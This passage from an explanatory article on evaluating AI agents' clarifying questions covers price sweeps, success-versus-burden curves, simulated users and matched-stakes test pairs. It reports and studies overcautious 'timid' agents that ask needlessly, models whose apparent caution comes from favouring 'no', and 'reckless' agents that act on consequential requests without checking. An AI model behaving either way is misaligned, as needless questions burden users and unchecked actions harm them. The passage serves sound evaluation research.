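| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | AmbigQA | 23.6 | 34.2 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | AmbigQA | 33.9 | 29.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | AmbigQA | 54.8 | 42.7 | 18.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, prompted | PACIFIC | 19.8 | 17.9 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained | PACIFIC | 35.4 | 29.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, prompted | PACIFIC | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
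| Qwen 3 4B, trained | PACIFIC | 6.3 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The prompted models had the reward formula and worked examples, but most hardly reacted to the price. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked twice as often when the price was high, while Gemini 3 Flash asked moderately less often. All of these models are now old, so current ones may well do better without special training.

The trained models all asked less as the price rose. At prices the 9B model had not seen in training, it asked at rates between those at neighboring prices. On ambiguous AmbigQA questions, the trained 9B model earned an average reward of 6.6, compared with an estimated best achievable reward of 15.8. The same model earned −34.5 with only a prompt, −20.1 when it also reasoned about the reward of each option, and 1.3 when it had to answer directly.

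A model that asks fewer questions as their price rises may still drop the wrong ones. Berant and colleagues therefore identified the individual cases where the best action changed as α rose from 0 to 20, usually because a question was no longer worth asking. The trained model made the right change in 45% of these cases on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC, compared with 3% and 2% for the prompted model. When the trained model changed its action, the change was right 49% of the time on AmbigQA and 58% on PACIFIC.

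The model's ability to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones improved less than its rewards did. On AmbigQA, the prompted model asked for clarification on 67% of the ambiguous questions and 65% of the clear ones, for a d′ of about 0.06. After training, the rates were 40% and 26%, for a d′ of 0.38. On PACIFIC, the rates rose from 18% and 5% to 43% and 21%, while d′ fell from 0.75 to 0.64. The trained model's rates combine several prices, and mixing different thresholds lowers d′, so its true discrimination is probably somewhat higher. Still, the PACIFIC results show little sign that training did more than make the model more willing to ask, adapt to the price, and write better questions and answers.

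Halving the price of a question has the same effect on the right decision as doubling the stakes, since only the ratio of price to stakes matters. An agent that responds correctly to a stated price could therefore respond correctly to stakes if someone supplied the ratio. But every correct answer in this study was worth 100, so the study didn't test whether an agent can work out the stakes for itself.

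### Testing at several prices

An evaluator can rescore the same conversations at different prices to see which agent suits which user, as with the break-even prices for capped agents. Rescoring can't show whether an agent adapts to the price, because the agent's behavior is already fixed. To test that, the evaluator has to tell the agent the price and rerun the tasks at each one.

In the example of a shared question budget, the first questions about the four bookings are worth 4.50, 3.00, 0.45 and 0.30. A calibrated agent asks all four at a price of 0.2, the two most valuable at a price of 1, and none at a price of 5. A timid agent asks all four at every price, and a reckless one asks none even when questions are free. An agent that merely becomes quieter also asks fewer questions as the price rises, but it may keep a low-value one, such as the question about the seat.

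The evaluator should therefore record which questions the agent stops asking as the price rises, as well as how many. If she can't estimate the questions' value, she can at least report how often the agent asks at each price, separating tasks that need a question from tasks that don't.

Testing an agent at a single price can be badly misleading. Compared with the trained Gemma model, Gemini 2.5 Flash looks like it asks too few questions when they are free and too many when they have a price of 20. Its actual fault is that it asks more at the higher price, when it should ask less.

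An agent might also learn to ask fewer questions whenever the price is a large number, without comparing it with anything. To check this, the evaluator can multiply the price and all the rewards by ten. The right decisions stay the same, so an agent that then asks fewer questions is reacting to the size of the number.

### Plotting success against burden

Not every agent understands a stated price, so the evaluator can also vary the instructions or the cap and plot success against the burden on the user for each setting. Suppose the agent in the invented example fails every task that needed a question it didn't ask and succeeds on all the others.

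| Agent | Questions per 100 tasks | Success (%) | Success if it asked as many at random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 95 | 75 |
| B | 88 | 98 | 94 |
| B, told to ask sparingly | 19 | 65 | 59.5 |

B has the highest success rate, but it asks 38 more questions than A for only three more successes. If B's instructions were loosened until it asked 50 questions, it would succeed on about 84% of tasks, 11 points lower than A's rate with the same number of questions. Comparing agents at the same number of questions removes the effect of their different thresholds for asking.

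A calibrated agent's curve rises steeply and then flattens, because it asks the most useful questions first. An agent that can't tell useful questions from useless ones produces a straight line from never asking to always asking. A timid agent's usual setting is far to the right on its curve, and a reckless agent's is far to the left. The rest of the curve shows whether the agent is also bad at choosing questions. If a reckless agent's curve climbs steeply as soon as its instructions encourage questions, it could already choose useful questions and only needed encouragement to ask them.

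The simulated user can distort the whole curve. Suppose a traveller has left out the date, the airport and the most she will pay. If she answers any question by listing all three, an agent that asks about her meal does as well as one that asks about the date, and poor questions look efficient. Stoisser and colleagues guarded against this by having the answering model respond only to the literal question and reveal a column only if the agent asked about it. But the model always answered, and answered truthfully, which overstates what a real user would provide. An unusually reserved simulated user understates it, so the evaluator should trust only the differences between agents that appear with both kinds of user.

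*AM-Bench* (2026) found that clarification rates also varied substantially with the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. Two models tested in different harnesses might ask for clarification at different rates for that reason alone.

### Matching the ambiguity and changing the stakes

The most direct way to test whether an agent asks more when a mistake would be worse is to use pairs of tasks with the same ambiguity but different stakes. Neither a price sweep nor a plot of unweighted success shows this.

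Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues tried something similar with people in *Act or Clarify?* (2026). They asked 120 participants to imagine receiving a request and to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to respond in various ways. In one scenario, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Opening the wrong cabinet does no harm, but in another scenario a mistake means breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

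Ratings for asking a clarifying question rose by about 20 points when there were two possibilities instead of one, and hardly changed with a third. Higher stakes raised these ratings by only 4.5 points (95% interval 0.4 to 8.5) and made people about 7 points less likely to go ahead without asking. People respond to stakes, at least in imagined situations, but so weakly that matching human behavior would be a poor target for an agent that makes payments.

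Agents may respond even less. Liu and colleagues compared tasks where the agent had to change something, such as deleting a file or sending an email, with tasks that only required a report. When agents should have held back, they did so 58.5% of the time on the first kind of task and 61.8% on the second. The two groups contained different tasks, so this isn't a matched comparison. Dong and colleagues found, in their questions about tools, that models responded to whether an action would help, but none was reliably more likely to take a very helpful action than a slightly helpful one. These were open models, and most answered without extended reasoning.

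A matched pair for the airline's agent could use the same message, "please put me on a later flight," and the same two available flights, but give one traveller a refundable ticket and the other a non-refundable one. The evaluator should also test both tickets with a clear request ("the 19:40 on Thursday"). The table shows what different agents would do, assuming that a question is worth the burden on the traveller only when the request is unclear and the ticket is non-refundable.

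| Agent | Clear, refundable | Clear, non-refundable | Unclear, refundable | Unclear, non-refundable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Acts | Acts | Acts | Asks |
| Timid | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Reckless | Acts | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Notices ambiguity but not stakes | Acts | Acts | Asks | Asks |
| Notices stakes but not ambiguity | Acts | Asks | Acts | Asks |

If the test included no clear requests, an agent that asks whenever a ticket is non-refundable would look perfectly calibrated. But a question about a clear request for a non-refundable ticket may be a reasonable or required confirmation, so the evaluator has to estimate the remaining chance of error before counting the question as timid.

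An agent might also pick up the stakes from the wording. In the high-stakes category of Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the danger is often clear from the instruction itself, for example when it extends an action from one person to an entire team. An agent could learn to pause at such phrases without weighing the consequences. A harder test keeps the request identical and puts the stakes in a record the agent must look up, such as the fare conditions. The evaluator can also add pairs in which alarming language comes with a trivial risk ("URGENT, this is extremely important" on a refundable ticket), to identify agents that ask more because of the tone.

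The answer format can cause a subtler error. A model that prefers the word "no" will seem cautious if it has to answer yes or no to "Should you go ahead?" Dong and colleagues reversed the wording of their questions so that "no" meant acting, and found that this preference accounted for most of the apparent caution of four of the 16 models they checked. Letting the agent ask or act in a working environment avoids the problem.

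The evaluator also needs enough pairs to rule out chance. An agent that asks inconsistently will sometimes ask about the non-refundable ticket and not the refundable one, so she should subtract the pairs where it does the reverse. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the agent asks only about the non-refundable ticket in 20 and only about the refundable one in 10. A split at least that uneven among those 30 pairs would happen about one time in ten even if the agent ignored the stakes.
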